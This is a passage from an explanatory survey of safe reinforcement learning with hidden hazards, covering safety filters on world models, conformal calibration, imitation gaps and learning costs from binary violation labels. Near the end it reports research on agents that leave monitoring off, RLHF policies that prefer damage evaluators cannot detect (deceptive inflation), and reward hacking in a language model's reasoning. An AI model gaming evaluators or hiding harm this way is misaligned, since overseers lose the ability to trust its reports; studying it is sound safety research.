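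They trained one world model on colour images alone and another on both colour and infrared images. Both used the infrared-based violation labels. For each model they then trained a safety filter with two parts. A critic estimates how close an action will bring the robot to a violation, and a fallback policy takes over when the critic estimates that the action will bring it too close. In the tests, the arm's normal policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter acted.

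The camera-only filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials (95% confidence interval 4% to 39%), and the filter with the infrared camera lifted it in all 20 (95% confidence interval 80% to 100%).

The camera-only filter failed because the fallback policy took control and then left the pan where it was. Late reaction was not the cause, since this filter took over earlier on average than the other one, at a brightness of 0.587 compared with 0.695. The infrared images covered 57 to 77°C, so if brightness rises evenly with temperature, these values correspond to about 69°C and 71°C.

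When Kim and colleagues gave the camera-only model a recorded sequence of actions that lifted the pan, it predicted a violation even though the wax had stayed below the limit. Across held-out recordings, 14.9% of its 16-step predictions were false alarms, against 0.4% for the model with infrared. A policy trained inside the camera-only model therefore has little incentive to lift the pan.

Kim and colleagues also built a simulation that shows this more clearly. A vehicle starts on a circular hot region and must leave before it overheats. Infrared images show its heat directly, but colour images show burn marks only after it has left the region. The filter with infrared drove the vehicle off in time, while the filter with only colour images stopped it inside the region. Colour images from inside the region look the same however hot the vehicle is, so the classifier can assign them only an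 average risk. A burnt vehicle outside the region, however, is a certain violation. The learned model therefore rates leaving as more dangerous than staying, and the policy avoids visible burn marks but lets the vehicle overheat.

### Measuring how much an observation shows about safety

A developer would like to find an estimation gap before the wax burns. Kim and colleagues propose mutual information as a test. Let $Y$ be the safety label and $X$ the observation. The entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y) \log_2 P(y)$ measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ measures how uncertain it is afterwards, on average. The normalised mutual information is the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes:

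$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

It is 0 if the observation is useless for telling safe from unsafe and 1 if it settles the matter.

For the delivery robot, a 10% risk that the shortcut is unsafe has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Silence reduces the entropy to 0.179 bits. A hum raises it to 0.890 bits, because the risk is then 31%, which is closer to even odds. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.364 bits, so the microphone removes 22% of the uncertainty. Accuracy stays at 90% with or without the microphone, because the shortcut is more likely safe than not even after a hum, and the most accurate guess is therefore always "safe".

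| Prediction from | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot: no sensor | 0 | 0.900 |
| Delivery robot: hum | 0.223 | 0.900 |
| Delivery robot: full view | 1 | 1 |
| Wax: colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 |
| Wax: infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 |
| Wax: both cameras | 0.853 | 0.979 |

A classifier with 87% accuracy can still miss many of the violations when most moments are safe, because recognising the safe ones is enough for a high accuracy. A developer could easily take the remaining errors for noise. The information figure for the colour camera is 0.221, which is about as much information as the hum gives the delivery robot.

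Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe moments, was 0.626 for the colour camera and 0.983 for infrared; guessing gives 0.5. Kim and colleagues prefer mutual information because it separates the two cameras more sharply, but a developer could have spotted the problem here from either measure.

The exact entropy given an image is hard to compute, so they estimate it by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on the encoder's output and calculating its cross-entropy, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the true label. In expectation, the cross-entropy is at least $H(Y \mid X)$, so the resulting information estimate is a lower bound. A low estimate can mean that the image lacks the information, that the encoder dropped it, or that a linear probe cannot extract it. The wax estimate also rests on only 40 trajectories, a tenth of which were used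 for evaluation.

### The rice experiment

To study the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle over a plate under the constraint that it not spill rice. They recorded 650 trajectories, half of them with an empty bottle, and labelled a violation when more than five spilled grains were visible in the colour image. One world model used only the colour camera, while the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger.

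The colour camera scores a nearly perfect 0.962 on the mutual information test, while touch alone scores 0.221. But the test measures only how well a sensor shows whether the robot is breaking the constraint now. The camera clearly shows rice that has already spilled, whereas the robot needs to predict the spill before it tilts the bottle.

Kim and colleagues then had the arm pour from a filled bottle 50 times with the filter switched off. The arm's policy plans in chunks of 16 actions, and for each spill they looked up the risk the world model had predicted for the chunk that caused it. The camera-only model had predicted a risk below 0.2 for more than half of these chunks, while the model with touch had done so for only one.

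Averaging over full and empty bottles only partly explains predictions that low. Half of the training bottles were full, so a model that had learned the average correctly should predict a risk near 0.5 for a tilt that would certainly empty a full one. The camera-only model probably also fitted its data poorly, or could not reliably predict whether the rice would come out within the 16 steps. More data or better training could reduce that part of the error, but could not bring the prediction for a full bottle close to 1 without doing the same for an empty one.

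The prediction gap is also hard to see in overall accuracy. On held-out recordings, the camera-only model predicted the outcome of 16 steps correctly in 98.2% of cases and the model with touch in 98.5%. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the models on only the cases where their predictions differed, and in those the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

### Using infrared images only in training

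The obvious remedy for an estimation gap is to add the missing sensor. When fitting it to every robot is too expensive, Kim and colleagues suggest using it only during training. Their third wax model received colour images and was trained to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images from its latent state. At deployment it needs only the colour camera.

The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but its encoder's normalised mutual information was only 0.15, no better than the original camera-only model's 0.221. This is expected because changing the training target cannot add information to a colour image.

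The filter could improve anyway because the right fallback does not depend on the temperature. Lifting the pan reduces the risk of overheating whether the wax is at 60°C or 71°C, and a model that has to reconstruct infrared images can learn this from its training data. In 16-step predictions, its F1 score for safe outcomes (which combines precision and recall) was 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the original camera-only model and 0.986 with both cameras. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the benefit came from a better latent state or from better predictions of how that state changes.

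The filter still could not time the lift accurately. It took over at an average brightness of 0.522, or about 67°C on the same even scale, with a standard deviation of about 4°C. The filter with a working infrared camera acted at about 71°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. If a recipe needed wax at 70°C, the camera-only robot would often take it off the heat too early. Lifting early does not matter in the experiment, where the only goal is to prevent overheating.

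Reinforcement learning was somewhat unstable, so Kim and colleagues ran the 20 trials on the best saved version of each policy. The confidence intervals therefore describe only the variation between trials of that version, and a second training run might give a different lift rate.

### Conformal calibration

To address the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues kept the world model unchanged and adjusted the risk threshold at which the robot stops. They set this threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past violations to limit how often a model misses new ones. They aimed to miss at most 12% of spills.

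1. They took the 50 spills from the unfiltered trials and noted the highest risk that the model had predicted during each chunk that caused a spill.
2. They sorted the 50 values and set the threshold at the sixth lowest.
3. In use, the robot carries out a chunk only if its highest predicted risk is below the threshold. Otherwise it stops moving.

If a new spill comes from the same process as the 50 recorded ones, its predicted risk is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible places in the ranking. In six of those places, the predicted risk is below the threshold and the robot spills the rice, so the probability of a missed spill is $6/51 = 11.8\%$. This holds even if the model is bad. If it underestimates the risk of spills, the threshold is set low enough to compensate, and the robot refuses more actions.

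Kim and colleagues tested each calibrated controller 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Sensors | Risk threshold | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Both controllers spilled in 14% of the trials with a full bottle, close to the target. The camera-only controller reached this rate by stopping whenever the predicted risk was 2% or more. It cannot tell full bottles from empty ones, so its pouring rates for the two are almost the same, and it can avoid spills only by pouring less from every bottle. The other controller used touch, which let it keep most of its harmless pours.

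Calibration also requires real violations. With $n$ recorded spills, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$, so 50 spills allow a guarantee of about 2%, and a guarantee of 0.1% requires 999. Collecting that many violations is acceptable when the harm is spilled rice, but not when it is injury. Stopping must also be safe. An arm can hold a bottle still, but a car that brakes whenever its predictions are uncertain may cause a different accident.

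### Hazards that are in the image but not in the latent state

The guarantee also covers only the average over all hazards. Mootz and colleagues show how much this average can hide, using a simulation where a ball has to roll through a U-shaped maze to a goal. The walls are fixed, but a block that the camera can see appears at a random position in each episode. The filter checks five pushes at a time, and a violation occurs if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

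They compared three ways to use the violation labels. The first leaves the world model unchanged and trains only a classifier on its latent state. The second adds label prediction to the world model's own training. The third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone and uses it only for safety. They then calibrated all three filters using conformal prediction, with a target miss rate of 2%.

Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes to check whether each latent state contained information about the block. The scenes in each pair differ only in the block's position, so that the same pushes are harmful in one scene and safe in the other.

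| Where the labels enter | Pairs judged correctly | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on an unchanged world model | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model's own training | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The unchanged world model received the block in its input but did not retain it, presumably because a small block contributes little to predicting how the ball moves. Its filter still met the 2% target overall because it caught nearly all collisions with the walls, but it missed 15% of the hazards caused by the block. Anyone who relies on a calibrated miss rate should therefore check it separately for the hazards that are hardest to see.

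More surprisingly, adding the labels to the world model's training hardly helped. The label loss may have had too little weight relative to the loss for predicting the next latent state. Mootz and colleagues gave the label loss a weight of one and trained that model once, so this result alone does not rule the approach out.

The latent state also affected how often the ball reached its goals. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall. With the filter that used the separate safety encoder, it still reached 72%, and wall contacts fell to 6%. With the two other filters, it reached only 39% and 32% of the goals because the filters kept stopping it. The filters differed more in how many safe actions they refused when the permitted miss rate was lower. At a permitted miss rate of 20%, all three refused about 4% of safe actions. At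 0.2%, the filter that used the unchanged world model refused 67%, and the one with the separate encoder refused 28%.

These refusals evidently depend on how easily the classifier can learn from its input, as well as on missing information. When the same small classifier received the full state, including the block's position, it still refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% target, more than with the safety encoder.

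### Copying a demonstrator who sees the hazard

Some robots learn by imitating a demonstrator instead of maximising a reward. Suppose a person who can see into the laboratory steers the delivery robot, taking the shortcut in the 90% of runs when it is safe and the detour in the rest. The recordings contain no violations. A copier that cannot see into the laboratory also learns to take the shortcut in 90% of runs, but it chooses independently of the measurements, so it spoils a measurement in $0.9 \times 0.1 = 9\%$ of runs. The copier earns the same average of 9.6 points as the person and takes each route as often as the person does, so a developer could not detect the violations from those figures.

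Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. They prove that a copier with observation $o$ learns the average of what the teacher does in all the states that produce $o$:

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big]$$

Here $S$ is the true state and $f$ is the function that reduces it to what the copier sees.

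A microphone helps such a copier only a little. The demonstrator takes the shortcut in 69% of runs with a hum and 97% of runs without one. A copier that reproduces these rates still violates the constraint in 7.5% of runs, compared with 2% for a robot that takes the detour after every hum. If the copier instead always chooses the demonstrator's more common action, it takes the shortcut every time and violates the constraint in 10% of runs.

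Copying a teacher first can also make reinforcement learning harder. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces four doors. One is worth 1 point but opens only with a code that the agent has to discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one wins 2 points and two lose 2 points each, and their positions change every time. The teacher knows which door wins 2 points and always opens it. A copier picks one of these three doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, whereas the code would earn it 1 point. It has never seen anyone enter the code, so it must unlearn the habit of picking among those three doors before it can start searching for the code. Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, call such teachers "impossibly good" because no learner with less information can reproduce their behaviour.

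A well-informed demonstrator also doesn't need to look for hazards. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) adapts a classic problem with two doors, where opening one gains 10 points of gold and opening the other loses 100 points to a tiger. Listening at the doors loses 1 point and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The demonstrator already knows and never listens, so the demonstrations never show the copier how to use the sensor that would reveal the hazard. The copier therefore opens a door at random and averages −45 points before discounting, while an agent that listens first gets 9.

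*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in AI models that answer questions about images. The student model receives the whole image, while its teacher receives an enlarged crop of the part that matters. In the training examples, that part typically takes up 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. Students trained by four published methods answered yes to false claims about an image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. They had learned to answer as confidently as the teacher without having its enlarged view. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but the students used it on only 7% to 59%.

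Dai and colleagues split the student's error into two parts. The first is the distance from the student's answer to the teacher's average answer over all the images that the student cannot tell apart, which better training can reduce. The second is the distance from that average to the teacher's actual answers, which remains until the student gets a better view. The student can get one here by zooming in, because the crop comes from its own image. They rewarded the student for zooming in on the right region, and their smaller model then zoomed in on 87% of questions and agreed to fewer false claims than the four earlier students.

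Zooming in would not let the delivery robot see through the laboratory wall. For such cases, *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives conditions under which copying is guaranteed to match the demonstrator's results. The copier's observations must account for every link between the demonstrator's choice and the outcome, apart from the effect of the choice itself. In the paper's example, a drone films cars from above and cannot see the tail lights that drivers react to. The lights affect both how a driver accelerates and whether that is the right thing to do. With the numbers chosen for the example, the driver scores 1 and a perfect copy scores 0.5. Copying would work if the lights influenced the driver but not the outcome. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the analysis to several actions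 in a row, with an example in which video recordings omit the sound of car horns.

One remedy, used in *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), is to train the teacher and the student to share a latent state that contains only what both can observe, and to let the teacher act only on that state. This teacher could not use its view of the laboratory, so it would have to find a policy that also works for the robot. The teacher must still be learning from rewards, so recordings of human experts cannot serve as the teacher.

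Another option is to give the copier a violation signal. A careful demonstrator's recordings contain no violations, so the copier of the delivery runs cannot sense the hazard and has no information that the shortcut can do harm. With a violation signal, it can learn that the shortcut can do harm, but like the sensor-limited robot, it still cannot sense the hazard.

In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) limit what a car can see in a driving simulator based on recordings of human drivers. They train the car either by imitation alone or by imitation plus a penalty for every moment in which it collides or leaves the road. With a view of 4 metres in each direction, the penalty reduced the share of scenarios in which the car left the road from 7.2% to 4.3%. The car learned to brake hard when something came into view, which the human drivers rarely had to do because they could see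 further ahead.

The penalty also reduced how often a car with an unrestricted view left the road, from 7.8% to 6.7%, so not all of the improvement comes from closing an imitation gap. Collisions hardly changed for the car with the 4-metre view, falling from 24.3% of scenarios to 24.25%. That car can see a fixed road edge before crossing it, but another vehicle can probably cover those 4 metres before the car can stop, even if it brakes hard.

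## What a violation label tells the learner and how blame is assigned to actions

In the wax experiment, every moment of every recording had its own violation label, but most reports of harm are less specific. A technician who finds a ruined measurement in the evening knows that the delivery robot broke the rule that day, but not on which trip or at which step. The learner then has to work out which of its actions to blame, a problem called credit assignment.

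### Forms of the signal

A numeric signal shows how far the robot was from the limit. Suppose the vibration in the laboratory rises linearly with the robot's speed, from 2 units at 0.5 metres per second to 4 units at 1 metre per second. If the limit is 5 units, the robot can work out that the fastest safe speed is 1.25 metres per second without breaking the rule. With one-bit labels, it would know only that the two speeds it tried were safe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) shows that bits can leave far more cases uncertain than numbers do, even when the numbers are noisy and the bits are exact.

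People find binary labels easier to give than numbers, though, and give them more consistently. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses them for both reasons.

A label can cover a single step, a stretch of steps or a whole episode. If the only label for a 1,000-step episode is "violated", the first violation could be at any of the 1,000 steps. If the learner also knows that the episode was still safe after step 20 but not after step 40, the first violation must be at one of the 20 steps from 21 to 40.

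A violation label can arrive late and still identify a particular step, as when a technician notes the time of each ruined measurement. But the robot may repeat the violation before the label arrives. A daily report without times gives the learner only one label for a day-long episode.

Some rules also depend on past steps. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a simulated car that may spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safety zone. The third step outside within that window is allowed but the fourth is a violation, even if the car is in the same place and takes the same action both times. Low and Kumar point out that a label can also depend on the past because the state description leaves something out. In that case, the history helps only if an earlier observation carried information about the missing part,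 as the hum does for the delivery robot.

### From one label to blame for each step

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) turns coarse labels into a cost for every step. It trains on recordings that run from the start of an episode up to some step, each labeled with one bit for whether the agent has broken the constraint by then. The learner receives neither the cost of each step nor the limit on the total cost. The method assumes that later actions cannot undo a violation.

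A recurrent neural network, meaning one with a memory, reads the states and actions in order and keeps a running summary of the episode. At each step, a second network compares the old summary with the new one and outputs a factor $q_t$ between 0 and 1. The estimated probability that the agent has not yet violated the constraint is the product of the factors so far:

$$\hat P(\text{no violation up to step } t) = q_0\, q_1 \cdots q_t$$

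Suppose an episode has three steps with estimated risks of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.02, where each risk is the chance of a violation at that step if none has happened earlier. The chances of avoiding a violation at each step are then 0.98, 0.70 and 0.98, and their product, 0.672, is the estimated chance that the whole episode has no violation. TraCeS estimates whether a violation has already happened in a recorded episode, whereas a safety critic estimates whether one will happen later.

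The training loss is the usual one for yes-or-no predictions. With $y = 1$ for an acceptable recording, $y = 0$ for a violation, and $\hat p$ for the product of the factors, it is

$$L = -\,y \log \hat p \;-\; (1-y)\log(1 - \hat p).$$

Since $\log \hat p$ is the sum of the terms $\log q_t$, this loss pushes on all of them equally. An acceptable label pushes each term up with strength 1, while a violation label pushes each one down with strength $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, which is 2.05 in the example. A single bad episode therefore gives the learner no reason to blame one step more than another, and it can assign different blame to different steps only by comparing episodes.

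Suppose the delivery robot rides a lift at the start of every run and then takes either the shortcut or the detour. Runs with the detour are always acceptable, so the factor for the lift must be 1. Runs with the shortcut are acceptable 90% of the time, so its factor must be 0.9. If the robot rode the lift only on its way to the shortcut, the labels would determine only the product of the two factors, and 0.9 and 1, 1 and 0.9, or 0.949 and 0.949 would fit equally well. An extra label just after the lift ride would determine the lift's factor, and therefore the shortcut's.

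Blame therefore reflects an action's association with violations. Low and colleagues describe the factors as a substitute cost that is useful for control, and do not claim to recover the true cost. In their benchmark tasks, an episode violates the constraint when it has more than 25 unsafe steps. The estimated cost typically peaks near the step where the count passes 25, although each earlier unsafe step added just as much to the count.

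### Training a policy on the estimated cost

TraCeS assigns a penalty of $-\log q_t$ to each step. In the three-step example, the penalties are 0.020, 0.357 and 0.020, so the middle step accounts for 90% of the total. The designer chooses the share $d$ of episodes that should be acceptable, usually 0.9 in the experiments, and the method limits the expected total penalty to $-\log d$, which is 0.105 when $d$ is 0.9. This limit is an ordinary violation budget, so any method for constrained problems can enforce it. Low and colleagues used PPOLag, the Lagrange-multiplier algorithm from the CRAX comparison.

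If the estimator is accurate, a policy that meets this limit also meets the target share, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The limit can be much stricter than the target. TraCeS caps the charge for one step at 7. If the estimator were certain about every episode and each violation added a charge of 7, a limit of 0.105 would allow violations in only 1.5% of episodes, although the designer allowed up to 10%.

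The policy also receives the running summary, so it can act on earlier observations. For a delivery robot with a microphone, a well-trained estimator would give the shortcut a factor of 0.692 after a hum and 0.973 in silence. Without the microphone, the factor would be 0.9 in every run. Credit assignment can identify the shortcut as the risky action, but it can't identify the runs in which the shortcut does harm.

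### How well TraCeS works

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks with eight random seeds each. The robots had to run or drive without exceeding a speed limit or leaving a zone. The trained policies had an average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler estimator without memory, trained on the same kind of label, stayed below the limit on 5 tasks. PPOLag, which was given the true cost of every step, did so on 7, because its policies tend to have costs close to the limit, on either side.

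These averages do not show how many episodes stayed within the cost limit of 25. The target was 90%, but on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, the average cost was 24.1, so many episodes may have exceeded the limit.

TraCeS also used more than one label per episode. It trained on about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled episodes per task, each with 20 to 50 labels, one every 5 or 20 steps. The estimator had also been pretrained on existing data. With 5,000 episodes that each had a single label at the end, the average cost was below 25 on two of four tasks, 26.6 on a third, and 50.8 on HalfCheetah, a running robot.

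With only 1,000 labelled episodes and the denser labels, TraCeS still kept the average below 25 on all 12 tasks. It chose the episodes to label based on the estimator's uncertainty about their total cost. When Low and colleagues chose the episodes at random instead, the average went over the limit on two tasks.

In a small test with a human labeller, HalfCheetah had to stay upright for 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled episodes per seed, it did so in 20 of 30 evaluation episodes (67%) with TraCeS and in 15 of 30 (50%) with RLSF, an earlier method.

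### Two earlier methods and what they assume

RLSF (Chirra et al.) assumes that every state-action pair is either safe or unsafe, and that the limit on the total cost is known. The evaluator watches an episode and marks each segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. A segment can be one step long or cover the whole episode.

RLSF gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. Chirra and colleagues chose this over multiplying probabilities, as TraCeS does, because the product shrinks toward zero over long segments, which makes training unstable. A thousand factors of 0.99, for example, multiply to about 0.00004. The classifier's best estimate of the chance that an action is safe in a given state is the share of that state-action pair's appearances that were in safe segments. If that share is below one half, the step gets a cost of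 1.

The rule for assigning costs can blame harmless steps. If the delivery robot violates the constraint in 60% of its early episodes, the harmless lift ride appears mostly in unsafe episodes and gets a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that the rule can overestimate a step's cost but never underestimate it, so a policy that meets the limit on the estimated cost also meets it on the true cost. In their driving tasks, they labelled each step separately because the untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe.

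The proof for RLSF assumes that the learner sees the full state. Without a microphone, the robot's shortcut looks the same in every run and is safe in 90% of them. RLSF therefore estimates a 0.9 probability that the shortcut is safe and, because this is above one half, sets its cost to zero. Even if the robot has a microphone and hears a hum, the estimate is 0.692 and the cost is still zero. The robot would take the shortcut every time and spoil a measurement in 10% of runs, just as it would with no violation signal. TraCeS keeps the probability, so it can still assign a cost to a 10% risk.

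Low and colleagues compared the two methods on eight tasks. The table shows reward and cost for four of them, where the cost limit is 25.

| Task | PPOLag with the true cost | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (speed limit) | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Walker2d (speed limit) | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |
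| CarCircle1 (stay in the zone) | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |

Neither method is consistently better. On Walker2d, RLSF earned more reward with almost no cost, but it used about 15,200 labelled episodes against 5,700 for TraCeS. The comparison also gave RLSF labels that don't mean what it assumes. They marked whether the total cost had passed 25, so every step after that point counted as unsafe, even if it was harmless. This probably made RLSF more cautious.

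The method of Low and Kumar, a predecessor of TraCeS, also multiplies per-step probabilities from a recurrent network. It learns the safety model once, before the policy, from about 400,000 labelled recordings per task. An agent learning the task without any constraint produced these recordings, so the method needs a setting where an agent can break the rules freely, such as a simulator. A version of the policy without access to the network's summary of the past did worse on three tasks, including one where a car had to circle without spending too long outside its zone.

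### Asking before acting

All three methods learn from violations that the agent has committed. SABRE, the algorithm of Bennett and colleagues, avoids this by querying a labeller between episodes about actions the agent has not taken. The query can pair any state the agent has visited with any available action, and the labeller says whether that action would be safe there.

SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and at least one policy known to be safe, such as standing still. It then repeats the following steps.

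1. It discards every candidate rule that contradicts a label.
2. It allows only policies that are safe under all remaining candidates, plus the known safe policy.
3. Among those policies, it looks for one that visits states where the remaining candidates disagree about some action.
4. It runs that policy and asks for labels only where the candidates disagree.

For example, suppose the candidate rules for the delivery robot are all possible speed limits. If the labeller has judged 0.5 metres per second safe and 1.5 unsafe, every remaining candidate permits 0.5 or less and forbids 1.5 or more. The robot asks the labeller only about speeds in between, and drives at 0.5 or slower until it has the answers.

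Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action in training if the true rule is among the candidates and the labels are correct. With high probability, the final policy is also close to the best safe one if an ordinary learning algorithm can reliably optimise any reward in the environment. The number of episodes grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward, but the number of labels grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. In a small simulated test with 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions, earned a near-optimal reward and needed labels for roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered.

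SABRE can work from images, but only if each image identifies the underlying state. Otherwise, the guarantee fails quickly. Suppose the robot without a microphone asks about the shortcut after a run in which no measurement was under way. The labeller answers "safe", all remaining candidates agree, and the robot never asks about the shortcut again. It then spoils a measurement in 10% of runs. If a later label contradicted the first, it would rule out every remaining candidate.

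### Modelling the bit as a probability

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, take a different approach with an algorithm called LoBiSaRL. They describe each state and action by a list of known features $\phi(s,a)$ and assume a generalised linear model, in which a weighted sum of the features determines the probability of a safe label. With the common logistic form, this is

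$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,a) = \frac{e^{x}}{1+e^{x}}, \qquad x = w \cdot \phi(s,a).$$

The agent estimates the weights $w$ from its labels, then subtracts a margin from the score $x$ to account for its remaining uncertainty. It acts only if the reduced score is still high enough. To be 95% sure that an action is safe, the reduced score must be at least 2.94.

Because the model predicts a probability, it can handle some hidden hazards. The delivery robot makes only one choice per run, so its observation can be used in place of the state. Without a microphone, the shortcut's score is 2.20 and the robot does not take it. With a microphone, the score is 3.58 in silence and 0.81 after a hum, so once the robot has enough labels, it takes the shortcut only in silence.

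Checking only the next action is not enough over many steps, because the agent can reach a state with no safe action left, such as a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour one metre from a wall. LoBiSaRL therefore requires a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly, that changes the state only a little at each step. It also assumes that similar states and actions have similar features. These assumptions limit how far the safety score can fall before the episode ends, and the agent takes an action only if the score would remain high enough after the largest possible fall.

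In tests on 100 random grids, where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time, LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions. An agent that checked only the next step averaged 3.3, and one that ignored safety averaged 26.8. LoBiSaRL earned 76% as much reward as the agent that ignored safety, while the agent that checked only the next step earned 86% as much. The safety labels came from the same kind of model that the algorithm assumes, so the tests do not show what happens when the features are wrong.

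| Method | What one label covers | What the designer must supply | Observation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | All steps so far | Target share of acceptable episodes | History that reveals the hazard |
| Low and Kumar | A stretch of steps | The same target, and a large set of labelled recordings | History that reveals the hazard |
| RLSF | A segment of chosen length | Limit on the total cost | Full state |
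| SABRE | One action, taken or not | Candidate rules that include the true one, and a safe policy | Full state |
| LoBiSaRL | One action taken | Features that determine safety, and a conservative policy | Full state |

### Missed violations and false warnings

If a labeller misses a share $m$ of violations at random, the reported rate is $(1-m)$ times the true rate. If half are missed, a 5% limit on reported violations allows a true rate of 10%. The delivery robot without a microphone would then take the shortcut every time, because its 10% of spoiled measurements would appear as 5%. A designer who knows the miss rate can keep the true rate within 5% by setting the limit on reported violations at 2.5%.

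False warnings make the robot too cautious. If the technician also reports a violation after 5% of harmless runs, a robot that always takes the detour already uses up the whole budget, and it can never take the shortcut. (Language-model agents that write their own safety rules can also receive spurious warnings.)

Low and colleagues tested both kinds of error by flipping labels at random, with 1,000 labelled episodes per run. How well TraCeS tolerated the errors depended on the task, although they describe it as robust to moderate noise. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average cost rose from 18.0 with correct labels to 33.9 with 5% of labels flipped, exceeding the limit of 25. On the other three tasks, the cost stayed within the limit with up to 10% of labels flipped. At 20%, it did so on only one of the four tasks.

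### Violations the labeller cannot see

A correction for the average miss rate no longer works if some violations are easier to miss than others. Suppose the building has two shortcuts, each with a reward of 10, and the detour still earns 6. The first shortcut passes a laboratory where a technician is always present. Taking it spoils a measurement in 10% of runs, and the technician reports every one. The second shortcut spoils a measurement in 20% of runs, but a technician is there to notice the damage in only one run in five, so its reported rate is 4%.

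Under a 5% budget for reported violations, the robot can take the first shortcut in at most half of its runs, for an average reward of 8. It can take the second in every run, for an average reward of 10. Training therefore favours the second shortcut, and the true violation rate is 20%, four times the budget.

Suppose the designer audits a period in which the robot used both shortcuts equally often and finds that the technicians reported 14 of every 30 violations. The designer therefore lowers the limit from 5% to 2.33%. The robot still earns more reward per reported violation on the second shortcut, so it takes that one in 58% of runs and the detour in the rest. The true violation rate is 11.7%. The correction fails because training raises the miss rate from 53% during the audit to 80% for the final policy.

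Counting an unmonitored run as safe is a mistake. Monitored Markov decision processes avoid it by representing missing feedback explicitly. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) marks an unobserved reward with a special symbol to distinguish it from a reward of zero. In one example, the agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but this incurs a penalty. Under the best policy, the agent leaves monitoring off and walks to the goal, because the reward counts whether or not the agent observes it.

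Harm should count whether or not anyone observes it. If the robot records whether a technician was present, it can estimate the risk from watched runs alone. It spoils a measurement in 20% of the watched runs past the second laboratory, which matches the true rate. A 5% budget then favours the first shortcut. This estimate is right only if the technician's presence is unrelated to the risk. If technicians came in only for robust measurements that rarely fail, the robot would underestimate the risk.

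Recording who was present also does not help if the technician is there but cannot detect the damage. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an agent trains on people's judgements of its behaviour. In their model, evaluators see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and judge the behaviour by that belief.

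Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training is guaranteed to produce at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, where the policy makes its performance look better than it is. For example, a robot might prefer damage the technician cannot detect. The second is overjustification, where the policy goes out of its way to make a good impression. The robot might move slowly past the technician's window even when there is no risk, and deliver its parcels late as a result.

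Lang and colleagues show that when a designer knows what the evaluators can see and accounts for it, the feedback is sometimes enough to determine the true objective, up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best. In other realistic cases, several objectives fit the feedback equally well, so the feedback cannot identify the true one.

A learner can also change the evidence that a labeller relies on. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a language model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

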